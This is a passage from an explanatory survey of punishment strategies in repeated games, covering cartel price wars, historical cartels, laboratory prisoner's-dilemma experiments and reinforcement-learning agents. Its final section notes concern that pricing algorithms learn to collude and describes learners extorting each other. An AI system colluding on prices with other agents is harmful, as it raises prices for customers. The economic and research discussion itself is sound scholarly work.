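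V = k + (c − k)(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + αδ(1 − δᵀ)).

A firm that exceeds its quota gains g today but raises the probability of a war from α to some higher number β. It keeps to the quota if

(1 − δ)g ≤ (β − α)δ(1 − δᵀ)(V − k).

The right-hand side is the added risk of a war multiplied by what a war costs the firm. The condition must hold for every amount by which a firm could exceed its quota. A longer war is a stronger deterrent, but it also costs the firms more when weak demand triggers it.

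Suppose two firms charge the monopoly price and share a profit of 1, but in one period out of ten customers buy nothing. Each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it. Colluding gives each firm an expected profit of 0.45 in a normal period, while undercutting gives it 0.9 but guarantees a price war. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a one-period war with zero profits doesn't deter undercutting, but a two-period war does. The firms then spend a sixth of the time at war and average about 0.38 each per period. If demand vanished more than 44% of the time, even a permanent war would not deter undercutting.

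No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and all of them know it. They still fight price wars because every firm would exceed its quota if they didn't, just as players in the noisy prisoner's dilemma have to punish apparent defections. The equilibrium is not WRP, since all the firms would gain by skipping the war. Green and Porter say that firms respond to a low price even when nobody has cheated because "everyone understands the incentive properties of equilibrium". This explains why the firms want a policy of fighting, but not why they would fight a particular war if they could meet and call it off.

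Price wars that start when no firm has cheated still reduce profits, so the cartel has a reason to make cheating less tempting. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) shows that the best quotas generally add up to more than the output that would maximise joint profit in a single period. The firms give up some profit in normal times in return for rarer or shorter wars.

### Low prices in booms

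In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) assume instead that firms know current demand before they set their prices, and see each other's prices afterwards. Undercutting is then most profitable in a boom, because there are more sales to take. The punishment depends on average future demand, so it is no harsher in a boom than in a slump. The cartel therefore lowers its price when demand is high, to remove the temptation to undercut.

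Suppose two firms with no costs face one customer in a slump and three in a boom, both equally likely, and each customer will pay up to 1. A firm that undercuts slightly gains about as much as its own share of the profit, which at a price of 1 is 0.5 in a slump and 1.5 in a boom. The punishment is permanent competition at zero profit, which costs a firm about 1.22 times its average profit per period when the discount factor δ is 0.55. If the price were always 1, average profit would be 1, so the punishment would not deter undercutting in booms. The firms can solve this by charging about 0.52 in booms, when each would then earn 0.79, still more than in a slump. With δ at 0.6 or above, they could charge 1 all the time.

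The low price during a boom is part of the agreement, though an observer might call it a price war. As in the models with perfect observation, the punishment itself never happens. Rotemberg and Saloner's model therefore predicts low prices while demand is visibly high, whereas Green and Porter's predicts that prices collapse after an unexpected drop in demand.

Rotemberg and Saloner's result is clearest when firms can expand output at constant cost. A firm near capacity gains little by undercutting in a boom, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) cites a 1992 model by Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak in which price wars are more likely in slack periods if capacity is expensive.

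### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Economists have tested both theories on the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railways that fixed freight rates between Chicago and the east coast. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the movements in prices and quantities. He rejected this and concluded that the railways had switched between collusive and competitive pricing. Green and Porter give a numerical example close to his estimates, in which each normal week carries a 2.5% chance of triggering a ten-week price war, so a war starts about once a year.

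We would also see switching if the cartel kept breaking down and forming again, as Stigler thought. The timing of the wars is more informative. Ellison (1994) estimated several models on the same cartel to study the causes of the wars, the cyclical pattern of prices and possible secret price cuts, and found some support for Green and Porter. Rotemberg and Saloner had argued that the railway wars supported their own theory because, on their reading, the wars came when demand was high. But Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added commodity prices and the rates of competing transport to the analysis, and found that unexpected market shocks, rather than demand cycles, set off the unstable periods.

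The timing of the railways' price wars therefore fits temporary Nash reversion better than it fits low prices in booms. But Green and Porter's model, in which nobody cheats or disputes market shares, leaves out much of what happened. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, notes that the committee's commissioner, Albert Fink, called the arrangement a "house of cards", and that it constantly faced cheating or demands from new entrants. One Canadian railway openly cut its rates to get a larger share of the livestock traffic. Arbitrators agreed with the railway, and the trouble ended.

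The railways were also deep in debt, which may have made them impatient. *The JEC Revisited* compares them with the express companies of the same period, which were all creditors and whose cartel had no breakdowns. This fits the basic theory, since firms that might go bankrupt next year have less reason to fear punishment, but a comparison of only two cartels is weak evidence.

### Six price wars over bromine

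Statistical tests can't determine why firms cut their prices, so Levenstein read the letters, contracts and internal memoranda of the cartel that sold bromine, a chemical used mainly in sedatives, between 1885 and 1914. Its members were small producers along the Ohio River, the companies that distributed their output, a German cartel and later the Dow Chemical Company. She classifies each of the cartel's six price wars as either a monitoring problem, in which firms couldn't tell whether others had kept the agreement, or a bargaining problem over the agreement's terms.

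| Price war | Length in weeks | Total fall in price | What started it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | 22 | 6% | Germans entered the US market to push Americans out of Europe | Bargaining |
| 1888 | 12 | 4% | Germans believed that Americans were exporting to Europe | Monitoring |
| 1891–92 | 82 | 39% | The agreement expired and the parties disputed new terms | Bargaining |
| 1902 | 6 | 43% | Dow signed up new distributors, and the old ones expected it to undercut them | Monitoring |
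| 1903 | 21 | None | Dow raised its price and the rival distributors refused to follow | Bargaining |
| 1905–08 | 201 | 57% | Germans retaliated for Dow's sales in Europe | Bargaining |

The cartel's price wars lasted 344 weeks in all, and only 18 of those weeks were due to monitoring problems. Levenstein describes the monitoring wars as short and mild, though the 43% price cut in 1902 was not mild. Even then, the price fell only to 25 cents a pound, above the roughly 21 cents she estimates for the one-shot equilibrium among the Ohio River producers. Neither monitoring war was as harsh as Nash reversion, let alone a stick-and-carrot punishment.

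Both price wars ended with an exchange of letters in which the firms assured each other that they would not compete on price. The firms in Green and Porter's model never do this. They fight to the end of the agreed period even though they know that nobody has cheated, while the bromine firms stopped as soon as they had cleared up the misunderstanding. These cases don't show that the bromine firms would have forgiven a proven cheat, since the suspected firm had apparently done nothing wrong in either.

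The harshest price war was over how to divide the market. When the Germans offered bromides in New York at half the going price, Dow stockpiled its output instead of matching them, and sold more in Europe, where prices were still higher. The price eventually fell to 13 cents, well below the 20 cents that Levenstein estimates for ordinary competition between Dow and the Germans. The war was severe enough to be the stick in a stick-and-carrot punishment, but it served to settle the terms of a new agreement. According to Herbert Dow, the Germans believed that a firm was entitled to keep under a truce whatever market share it had won in the fight, which gave both sides a reason to keep cutting prices.

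In Miller and Watson's theory talks never fail, so the theory can't explain such a war by itself. Levenstein suggests that private information can. The Germans had doubted that Dow's costs were so low, and were convinced only when Dow kept selling at low prices for years. Under the 1908 settlement, Dow received up to $32,000 a year for staying out of Europe.

The letters also show that threats worked. In the 1890s Midland, Dow's predecessor, could produce more than 350,000 pounds a year but accepted a limit of 200,000, because the distributors claimed to have 800,000 pounds in stock that they could put on the market. Midland's negotiator asked to see the books to check the claim. Its treasurer expected to come out of a fight "with feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken, and breath spasmodic". In August 1914 the First World War left the Germans unable to retaliate, and within days Dow raised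 its price without telling them and offered to supply British customers. Repeated-game theory predicts this kind of behaviour when there is no next encounter.

### Paying back the excess

The 1908 agreement between Dow and the Germans still threatened price wars, but the firms never used them. When bromides turned up on the wrong continent, the firms analysed the chemicals to identify the producer, which then paid the other side. Levenstein thinks the firms had learned from experience, and that it was easier to find out who had cheated because the cartel had fewer members.

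American sugar refiners also preferred discussion to price wars. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from the weekly meetings of the refiners' association, the Sugar Institute, which operated in the late 1920s and the 1930s. The refiners standardised their business practices, rather than fixing prices directly, so that price cuts would be easy to see. They used the meetings to decide whether anyone had cheated. Genesove and Mullin reported in 2001 that refiners did cheat and that the others retaliated only to a limited extent. This restraint fits neither permanent Nash reversion nor an optimal penal code, but it makes sense if firms often misread each other.

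Payments became routine in the international cartels of the 1990s. Between 1988 and 1992, 21 chemical manufacturers from seven countries joined cartels in bulk vitamins, most of which lasted until early 1999. Hoffmann-La Roche found its vitamin cartels so profitable that it helped set up a cartel in citric acid in 1991, and a year later Archer Daniels Midland carried the practice from citric acid to lysine, an animal feed additive. The members of these cartels agreed on market shares. In vitamins, they corrected departures from those shares at the end of the year by selling to each other.

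Suppose two firms have quotas of 50 units each, a cartel price of 10 and a unit cost of 4, so each should earn 300. One firm secretly charges 9 and sells 60 units, which leaves the other with 40. At the end of the year, the firm that exceeded its quota has to buy 10 units from the other at the cartel price instead of producing them itself. It ends up with 240 and the injured firm with 300, so cheating lowers its profit. If the first firm had sold the extra 10 units by luck at the full price, the same purchase would have left both firms with 300. The firms therefore don't need to know whether anyone cheated, and bad luck doesn't start a price war.

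Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) find that in markets where firms see each other's sales but not prices, price wars that hurt all firms equally may not sustain any collusion. Suppose total sales are fixed and two firms start a war whenever their sales differ by more than 10 units. A firm that cuts its price slightly is more likely to outsell its rival by more than 10 units, but less likely to be outsold by that much. These effects cancel out for a small cut, so the firm gains customers without making a war more likely. In their model, collusion can survive if firms that sell more than their quotas compensate those that sell less.

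Reporting sales honestly can be expensive, because a firm that admits to selling too much has to pay. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, Harrington and Skrzypacz derive conditions under which firms still report their sales truthfully and base the payments on these reports. They think this describes the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels well.

These schemes are closer to repentance than to Nash reversion or a stick-and-carrot punishment, except that the deviating firm makes a payment instead of being exploited for a period. Like any fine, the payment must be backed by a threat against firms that refuse to pay. If the threat is to end the cartel for good, all the members would prefer not to carry it out.

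### Meetings, surveys and cartels that got caught

The assumption that competitors can't talk after someone has cheated poorly fits the best-documented cartels. The sugar refiners met every week, and the vitamin producers met regularly despite the risk of prosecution. They could have called off a punishment at these meetings, and the records suggest that they used the meetings mainly to avoid having to punish at all.

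Levenstein and Suslow reach a similar conclusion from a survey of many cartel studies. Cartels do use price wars and payments to deter cheating, but successful ones rely more on checking each other, for example through joint sales agencies or regular reports to a third party. Cartels in these studies last about five years on average, though many break up within a year and some last for decades. Cheating only occasionally causes the breakup. New competitors and disputes over how to adapt the agreement are more common causes, and the price wars that do occur often come from such disputes. The vitamin C cartel, for instance, collapsed in 1995 as Chinese producers expanded. Most large studies can't separate punishments from breakdowns, so the survey gives no reliable figure for how often cartels punish cheating.

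The way these cases came to light probably affects which punishments we see. Much of the evidence on modern cartels comes from courts and competition authorities, and Levenstein and Suslow warn that we don't know whether undetected cartels behave the same way. Sales reports, meetings and payments between competitors leave evidence for investigators. Firms that collude without contact, by watching market prices or through pricing software, leave much less evidence and can't arrange compensation as easily. Price wars of the kind Green and Porter describe may therefore be more common than they appear from court records. The railway and bromine cartels are useful here because prosecutors didn't select them, although both operated when firms could collude far more openly.

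## Punishment strategies in laboratory experiments

Records of real cartels show what firms did, but seldom what they would have done if a rival had cheated. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and the discount factor, record every choice and ask people what they plan to do. Most experiments have used the prisoner's dilemma.

### Games that end at random

Experimenters cannot run a game forever, so they end it at random. After each round, a computer continues the game with a fixed probability that everyone knows, such as 3/4. Otherwise the game ends and the computer pairs each subject with someone new. Subjects earn the total of their payoffs from all rounds, so if they care only about expected earnings, the probability of continuing is equivalent to the discount factor δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978.

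Subjects may not believe that a game could go on for hours, but they seem to understand the odds fairly well. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the draft of a survey published in 2018, cite an experiment in which subjects guessed how long a game would last. The average guess was 1.96 rounds when the probability of continuing was 1/2 and 3.81 when it was 3/4, close to the expected lengths of 2 and 4.

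The probability of continuing affects cooperation much more once subjects have experience. The survey pools 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, and its estimates for Roth and Murnighan's payoffs also apply to the running game, since the two are equivalent. Raising the probability of continuing from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases predicted first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first game that subjects play, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth.

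A credible threat is not enough to make people cooperate, because they also have to expect their partner to cooperate. Suppose a player in the running game is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and thinks the partner is choosing between the same two strategies. At δ = 0.4, grim trigger is an equilibrium, but it does better than always defecting only if the partner chooses it with a probability of at least 75%. At δ = 0.9, the required probability is about 6%. In the pooled data, 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when the required probability was no more than one half, and 16% did when it was higher.

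### Working out what strategy someone is using

Experimenters see how subjects respond only to the histories that occur, so they usually list candidate strategies and estimate what share of subjects uses each. In the statistical model, every subject sticks to one strategy but sometimes makes a mistake. The estimates are the shares and the mistake rate that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose subjects follow their strategy 90% of the time. A subject cooperates in round 1 while the partner defects, then defects in round 2 while the partner cooperates, and defects again in round 3. Grim trigger prescribes all three choices, so their probability under that strategy is 0.9³, or 0.73. Tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation in round 3, so the subject's defection there would be a mistake, and the probability falls to 0.08. The choices in this game are therefore nine times as likely under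 grim trigger, and the model combines such comparisons across all the games a subject plays.

If both players cooperate throughout, the method cannot distinguish between grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, because the choices fit all three equally well. The results also depend on the list of candidate strategies. If the list omits a popular strategy, most of its share goes to the most similar one on the list. For one treatment of a 2011 experiment, the estimated share of grim trigger was 27% with six candidates and 4% with eleven.

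The alternative is to have subjects write down a strategy. But people may not think in complete plans, and asking for one may change how they play. They may also struggle to express what they do, or the form may not allow them to. In *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma* (2010), an early draft of a study they published in 2019, Dal Bó and Fréchette had subjects design strategies to play in their place, and found that this had a negligible effect on behaviour. They also collected the subjects' own choices, and the results of applying the statistical method to them broadly agreed with the strategies the same people had written.

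### Always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. Each player got 25 if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated, depending on the treatment. The table gives the percentage of subjects using each of the three main strategies. The first number in each cell is the statistical estimate from the late games of this experiment, and the second comes from the strategies that subjects wrote down in the later study, which used equivalent payoffs. A dash means that the study did not include the treatment.

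| Probability of continuing | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 92 / 53 | 8 / 5 | 0 / 6 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 78 / – | 10 / – | 4 / – |
| 0.5 | 48 | 53 / 25 | 38 / 19 | 0 / 36 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 65 / 47 | 35 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 11 / – | 33 / – | 27 / – |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0 / 12 | 56 / 30 | 12 / 35 |
| 0.9 | 32 | – / 14 | – / 39 | – / 17 |
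| 0.95 | 32 | – / 22 | – / 25 | – / 6 |

Always defecting becomes much less common as cooperation becomes more rewarding. The split between tit-for-tat and grim trigger is less certain, because the two strategies differ only after someone has defected. With a probability of 0.75 and a payoff of 48, the two studies estimate similar combined shares for these strategies, 68% and 65%, but very different shares for each one.

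Always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together account for most subjects in 15 of 17 treatments in the survey, and for at least 70% in 11. Most people who cooperate therefore threaten to punish. But many of them use tit-for-tat, which is usually not subgame perfect because an injured player would do better to let the offence pass. Some subjects use a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting, which accounted for up to 14% of the written strategies.

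Knowing that cooperation could survive renegotiation does little to predict whether people achieve it. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that, under most definitions of renegotiation-proofness, cooperation could survive in five of their six treatments. Average first-round cooperation in those five ranged from 19% to 85%.

Subjects seem to cooperate mainly to influence what their partner does next. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, subjects could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. They cooperated more when the game would continue, and few returned a partner's cooperation in the last round. This fits the theory's account of why threats work, even though many of the threats people use are not equilibria.

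### Mistakes make people slower to punish

In most of these experiments a defection is always deliberate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), instead had a computer reverse each intended move with a probability of 1/8. Subjects learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times that amount, compared with 3 times in the running game. With the multiple of 4, they also ran treatments with an error rate of 1/16 and with no errors.

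They measured leniency by how often a player continued to cooperate after the partner's first defection, and forgiveness by how often a player who had responded to a defection by defecting then returned to cooperation. The following results are for the highest benefit:

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
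| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Errors made people slower to punish and quicker to forgive. Many subjects explained that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake, which is sensible when errors are common. It is less clear why people were, if anything, more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8.

The most common cooperative strategies in these noisy games were versions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger that wait for two or three defections in a row before punishing. At the error rate of 1/16, an estimated 42% of subjects defected only after three consecutive defections by their partner, and another 24% only after two. Strategies that look back no further than the previous round accounted for 76% of subjects in comparable games without errors, but only 33% in the noisy games.

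In the three noisy treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies were lenient. Yet 14% to 23% of subjects always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues think these subjects had not finished learning, since always defecting is the best response for someone who expects most others to do the same.

Leniency can also be exploited. A partner who waits for two defections in a row never punishes someone who alternates between defecting and cooperating, unless an error occurs. Waiting for two defections and then punishing for one round is therefore not an equilibrium in any treatment. Grim trigger with the same delay is an equilibrium when the benefit is highest and the error rate is 1/8, but not when there are no errors. Without errors, players would defect once at the start because the first defection goes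 unpunished. With errors, a player who has just defected risks permanent punishment, since an accidental defection in the next round would trigger it.

The entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which found a statistically significant result in the same direction.

### Fixed rules or random choices

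All these estimates assume that people follow fixed rules and sometimes make mistakes. Yves Breitmoser argued in 2015 that most experienced subjects randomise instead. Under the strategy he calls semi-grim, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random after a round in which only one of them defected. With a continuation probability of 0.75 and a payoff of 48, a model with eleven fixed rules assigns 55% of subjects to tit-for-tat, whereas Breitmoser assigns 90% to semi-grim.

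Unlike a tit-for-tat player, a semi-grim player is as likely to cooperate after cooperating while the other player defected as after defecting while the other cooperated. If Breitmoser is right, people punish defection less reliably than tit-for-tat or grim trigger implies, and offenders make amends less reliably than tit-for-tat implies.

Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five fixed strategies (the three main ones, suspicious tit-for-tat and always cooperating) fit 84% of play with no allowance for mistakes. This figure covers games after a subject's fourth that lasted more than one round, and it falls to 79% for those that lasted more than two. The reply is weaker than it sounds because many short games contain only mutual cooperation or mutual defection, after which semi-grim makes the same choices as several of the fixed strategies.

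A more direct test lets subjects write down probabilities instead of definite actions. When experimenters did this, most subjects chose to randomise after some outcomes, but they did so less with experience and moved towards tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defecting. Both sides may therefore be partly right, with randomising more common among people still learning.

### Talking after someone has cheated

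Experimenters have tested whether a chance to talk after an offence weakens the threat of punishment, as the renegotiation objection predicts. They have used pairs of games that resemble Ray's two-period example. Subjects can cheat in the first game, and the second has a better and a worse equilibrium.

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had subjects play two games. In the first, each subject chose Low, Medium or High (Cooper and Kühn, *Online Appendix*). The second was based on what players would earn in an ongoing relationship if they followed grim trigger or always defected. Cooper and Kühn compared several kinds of communication, including a short list of permitted messages, free chat before the first game, and a further chance to talk between the two games.

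In an earlier draft of *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2009) report that free chat supported collusion much better than a limited list of messages. When subjects could not say how they would respond to cheating, collusion rose briefly and then collapsed. With free chat, it declined at first but later recovered. Credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages, and promises to collude also helped. However, subjects made no credible threats in a treatment with a limited list that included threats of punishment.

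The chance to renegotiate increased collusion, contrary to the prediction. Subjects often used the second conversation to reproach cheats harshly, which Cooper and Kühn interpret as an effective punishment that requires little sacrifice. This also fits the theory, because telling someone off, unlike a price war, does almost no harm to the injured player and may even be satisfying, so there is little to renegotiate.

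Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström reported the opposite pattern in 2012, also in a two-stage game. Messages before the game increased cooperation significantly only if subjects could not talk again between the stages, as the renegotiation objection predicts. Talk can therefore weaken a threatened punishment or provide a new one, but two experiments with different games are too few to show when each effect will dominate.

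People may also not treat such games as a relationship at all. Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel had subjects play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and then a coordination game, without exchanging messages. Behaviour in the coordination game hardly depended on whether the players had cooperated in the round before it. Subjects apparently didn't use the worse equilibrium as a punishment on their own, which may be why explicit threats made such a difference in Cooper and Kühn's experiment.

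### Paying to punish

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can punish only by withholding cooperation. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak gave subjects a third option, paying 1 unit to make their partner lose 4, while a control group could only cooperate or defect. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75.

The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, because the cost of the punishments offset the gains. The subjects who earned most overall tended to punish least. This correlation could arise partly because subjects with cooperative partners earn a lot and have little reason to punish, so it doesn't show that each of the others would have earned more by not punishing.

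### Punishments that people rarely use

People usually punish by refusing to cooperate, either for good or until the other player cooperates again. They wait longer before punishing if the defection might be a mistake. They much less often use the punishments that theorists designed to be short and credible or to survive renegotiation.

The simplest stick-and-carrot punishment in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect for one round and then return to cooperation. The strategy win-stay, lose-shift does this by cooperating whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used it, although some evolutionary models favour it and it was an equilibrium in their treatment with the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8. Dal Bó and Fréchette had estimated its share at no more than 2% in any treatment. A version with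 two rounds of mutual defection reached 24% in their most favourable treatment and 0% in the other five. People may find it odd to cooperate with someone who has just defected, even if the defection was part of an agreed punishment.

These results provide little evidence about the harshest penal codes, because these codes cannot improve on grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma. A fairer test would use a market in which firms choose quantities.

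Repentance is hard to detect because it looks like tit-for-tat at first. The two differ only in the second round after a lone defection, when a tit-for-tat offender copies the retaliation and a repentant one keeps cooperating. Experiments that don't include repentance among their candidate strategies would therefore tend to classify repentant players as users of tit-for-tat.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues calculated the value of repentance in these noisy games. They also added it to the candidate strategies and estimated each strategy's share again. Most of the share previously assigned to tit-for-tat went to repentance. Some people may therefore use a punishment that would survive renegotiation without anyone suggesting it to them. They are probably a minority, since the original estimates for tit-for-tat were only 6–9% in the three noisy treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium,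 and 19% in the one where it was not.

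## Punishment learned by algorithms and language models

Human subjects are familiar with threats and retaliation before an experiment begins. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually starts with random behaviour and adjusts it according to the payoffs it gets. When two such algorithms play a repeated dilemma, they have to learn any punishment they use, and in the simplest case they do not learn to punish.

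### Why independent learners defect

Suppose that in the running game a player's partner cooperates with probability p if the player cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if the player defected. Cooperating costs the player 1 today. It also raises the chance of the partner's cooperation tomorrow, which is worth 3, by p − q. Cooperation therefore pays when

3δ(p − q) ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.9, p must exceed q by at least 0.37. A partner with random initial behaviour is, on average, equally likely to cooperate in either case, so the player learns to defect, and the partner learns the same from the player.

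A player could escape this outcome by becoming more responsive, which would make cooperation worthwhile for the partner. But an independent learner treats the partner's current behaviour as a fixed part of its environment. A threat is useful because it changes the partner's behaviour, so this kind of learning doesn't account for its benefit.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2017) trained pairs of independent learners on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate, −2 if both defect, 0 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone. Grim trigger would sustain cooperation here at any δ of at least 1/2, but at δ = 0.96 the learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff from permanent defection. According to Burkov and Chaib-draa, most learning algorithms for repeated games before 2013 settled on behaviour that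 ignored history, so they could not threaten to punish defection.

### Tit-for-tat built from two policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by designing the punishment themselves and using learning only to fill in the details. Their program is meant for games in which cooperation takes a whole sequence of moves. It works as follows:

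1. Before the game, train one pair of policies selfishly, so that each player maximises its own score. Train a second pair to maximise the sum of both scores.
2. Start by following the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, estimate how much the partner gained compared with the move that the cooperative policy would have chosen, and keep a running total.
3. When the total passes a threshold, follow the selfish policy for k turns. Choose k so that the partner loses more than a fixed multiple of what it gained.
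4. Return to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the running example, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough unless the multiple is 2 or more.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the program in a game called Coins, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

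| Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Loss from using it, instead of defecting, against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Tit-for-tat built from both policies | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Grim trigger did as badly as constant defection because it treated even harmless departures from its own cooperative policy as offences. Measuring offences by what the partner gained avoids this. In a further test, a new selfish learner that trained against the tit-for-tat program learned to cooperate, while one that trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

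Two patient tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich say they are not, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, but always cooperating earns no more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself does. The pair does not meet the stricter standard of subgame perfection, and neither do two copies of Lerer and Peysakhovich's program. If one copy defects by accident, the other punishes it. The first copy would do best to defect until the punishment ends, but it is programmed to cooperate, count the punishment as a new offence and retaliate. With one-round punishments in the running game, the two copies then take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do.

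If both copies instead defected during the punishment phase, the threat would be subgame perfect in the running game for any δ ≥ 1/2, but it would still not be renegotiation-proof.

### Counting the effect on the other's learning

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule itself. Their method, known as LOLA, evaluates a player's policy against the policy that the opponent will have after its next learning step. Suppose each policy has a single parameter, θ₁ for player 1 and θ₂ for player 2, and let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected payoffs. An independent learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁. If the opponent learns in steps of size η, LOLA adds a second term to this movement:

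η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first derivative measures how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's policy. The second measures how player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns. A player who becomes more responsive makes cooperation more profitable for the opponent, and the extra term counts this as a benefit.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA players averaged −1.06 per round and behaved in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for independent learners. When they estimated the derivatives from samples of play, their average fell to −1.17 and their rate of tit-for-tat behavior fell to 66%. When a LOLA player faced an independent learner, the LOLA player averaged −1.28 and the independent learner −1.54, and both did better than two independent learners would have.

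The threat that LOLA players learn is usually not subgame perfect. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only at a discount factor of δ = 1/2, far below the 0.96 used in training. The learning rule favours a disposition to retaliate, much as updateless decision theory does, whether or not retaliating still benefits the player once the opponent has defected.

LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an independent learner, which is false when both players use it. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

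Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler rule with a similar effect. The *advantage* of a move is how much better it turns out than the player's average prospects in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes moves with a high advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces player 1's advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βδ × (discounted sum of player 1's past advantages) × A₂,

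where A₂ is the opponent's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. If the game has gone well for player 1 so far, the sum is positive, and player 1 learns to favour moves that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative, and player 1 learns to favour moves that hurt the opponent. Reward and punishment both follow from the sign of this one product.

In 16-round prisoner's dilemma games with a δ of 0.9, players trained with this rule again ended up close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues prove that the rule does not move players away from a Nash equilibrium once they reach it. This is a weak guarantee for cooperation, because permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium.

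### Training against varied partners

These methods use a learning rule with a built-in assumption about how the opponent learns or chooses. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning by varying the partners. Their players were sequence models, the general type of network behind language models, and could use the whole history of a game. Each played half its games against another learner and half against a simple random strategy, defined by a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the players which kind of partner they faced, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

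Players trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. Players that met only other learners, or that received information about their partner at the start, ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps.

A player that has met many kinds of partner learns to work out the current partner's strategy and adapt to it within a single game, which leaves the player open to extortion. In the running game, for example, an extortioner could cooperate half the time after its partner cooperated and always defect after its partner defected. At δ = 0.9, a partner that adapts does best by always cooperating, and gets 0.5 per round while the extortioner gets 2.5. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive player and trained a new one against it, the new player learned to extort it. When they then trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards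 cooperation, and both ended up cooperating more.

This cooperation cannot be subgame perfect, because every game had a known end after 100 rounds. The same is true of the 16-round games above. Weis and colleagues use 100 rounds to approximate an endless game and consider that long enough for networks as small as theirs. A more capable learner might discover that defecting in the last round goes unpunished.

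The original problem also arises with language models, even though their training data includes text about reciprocity. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that independent reinforcement learning made the models greedier in all the social dilemmas it tested, and uses Advantage Alignment to counter this.

### Price wars between pricing programs

Regulators worry that pricing algorithms might learn to collude. In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) simulated two firms, each with a unit cost of 1, that sold similar but not identical products. The equilibrium price of the one-shot game is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm used a Q-learning program to choose among 15 prices.

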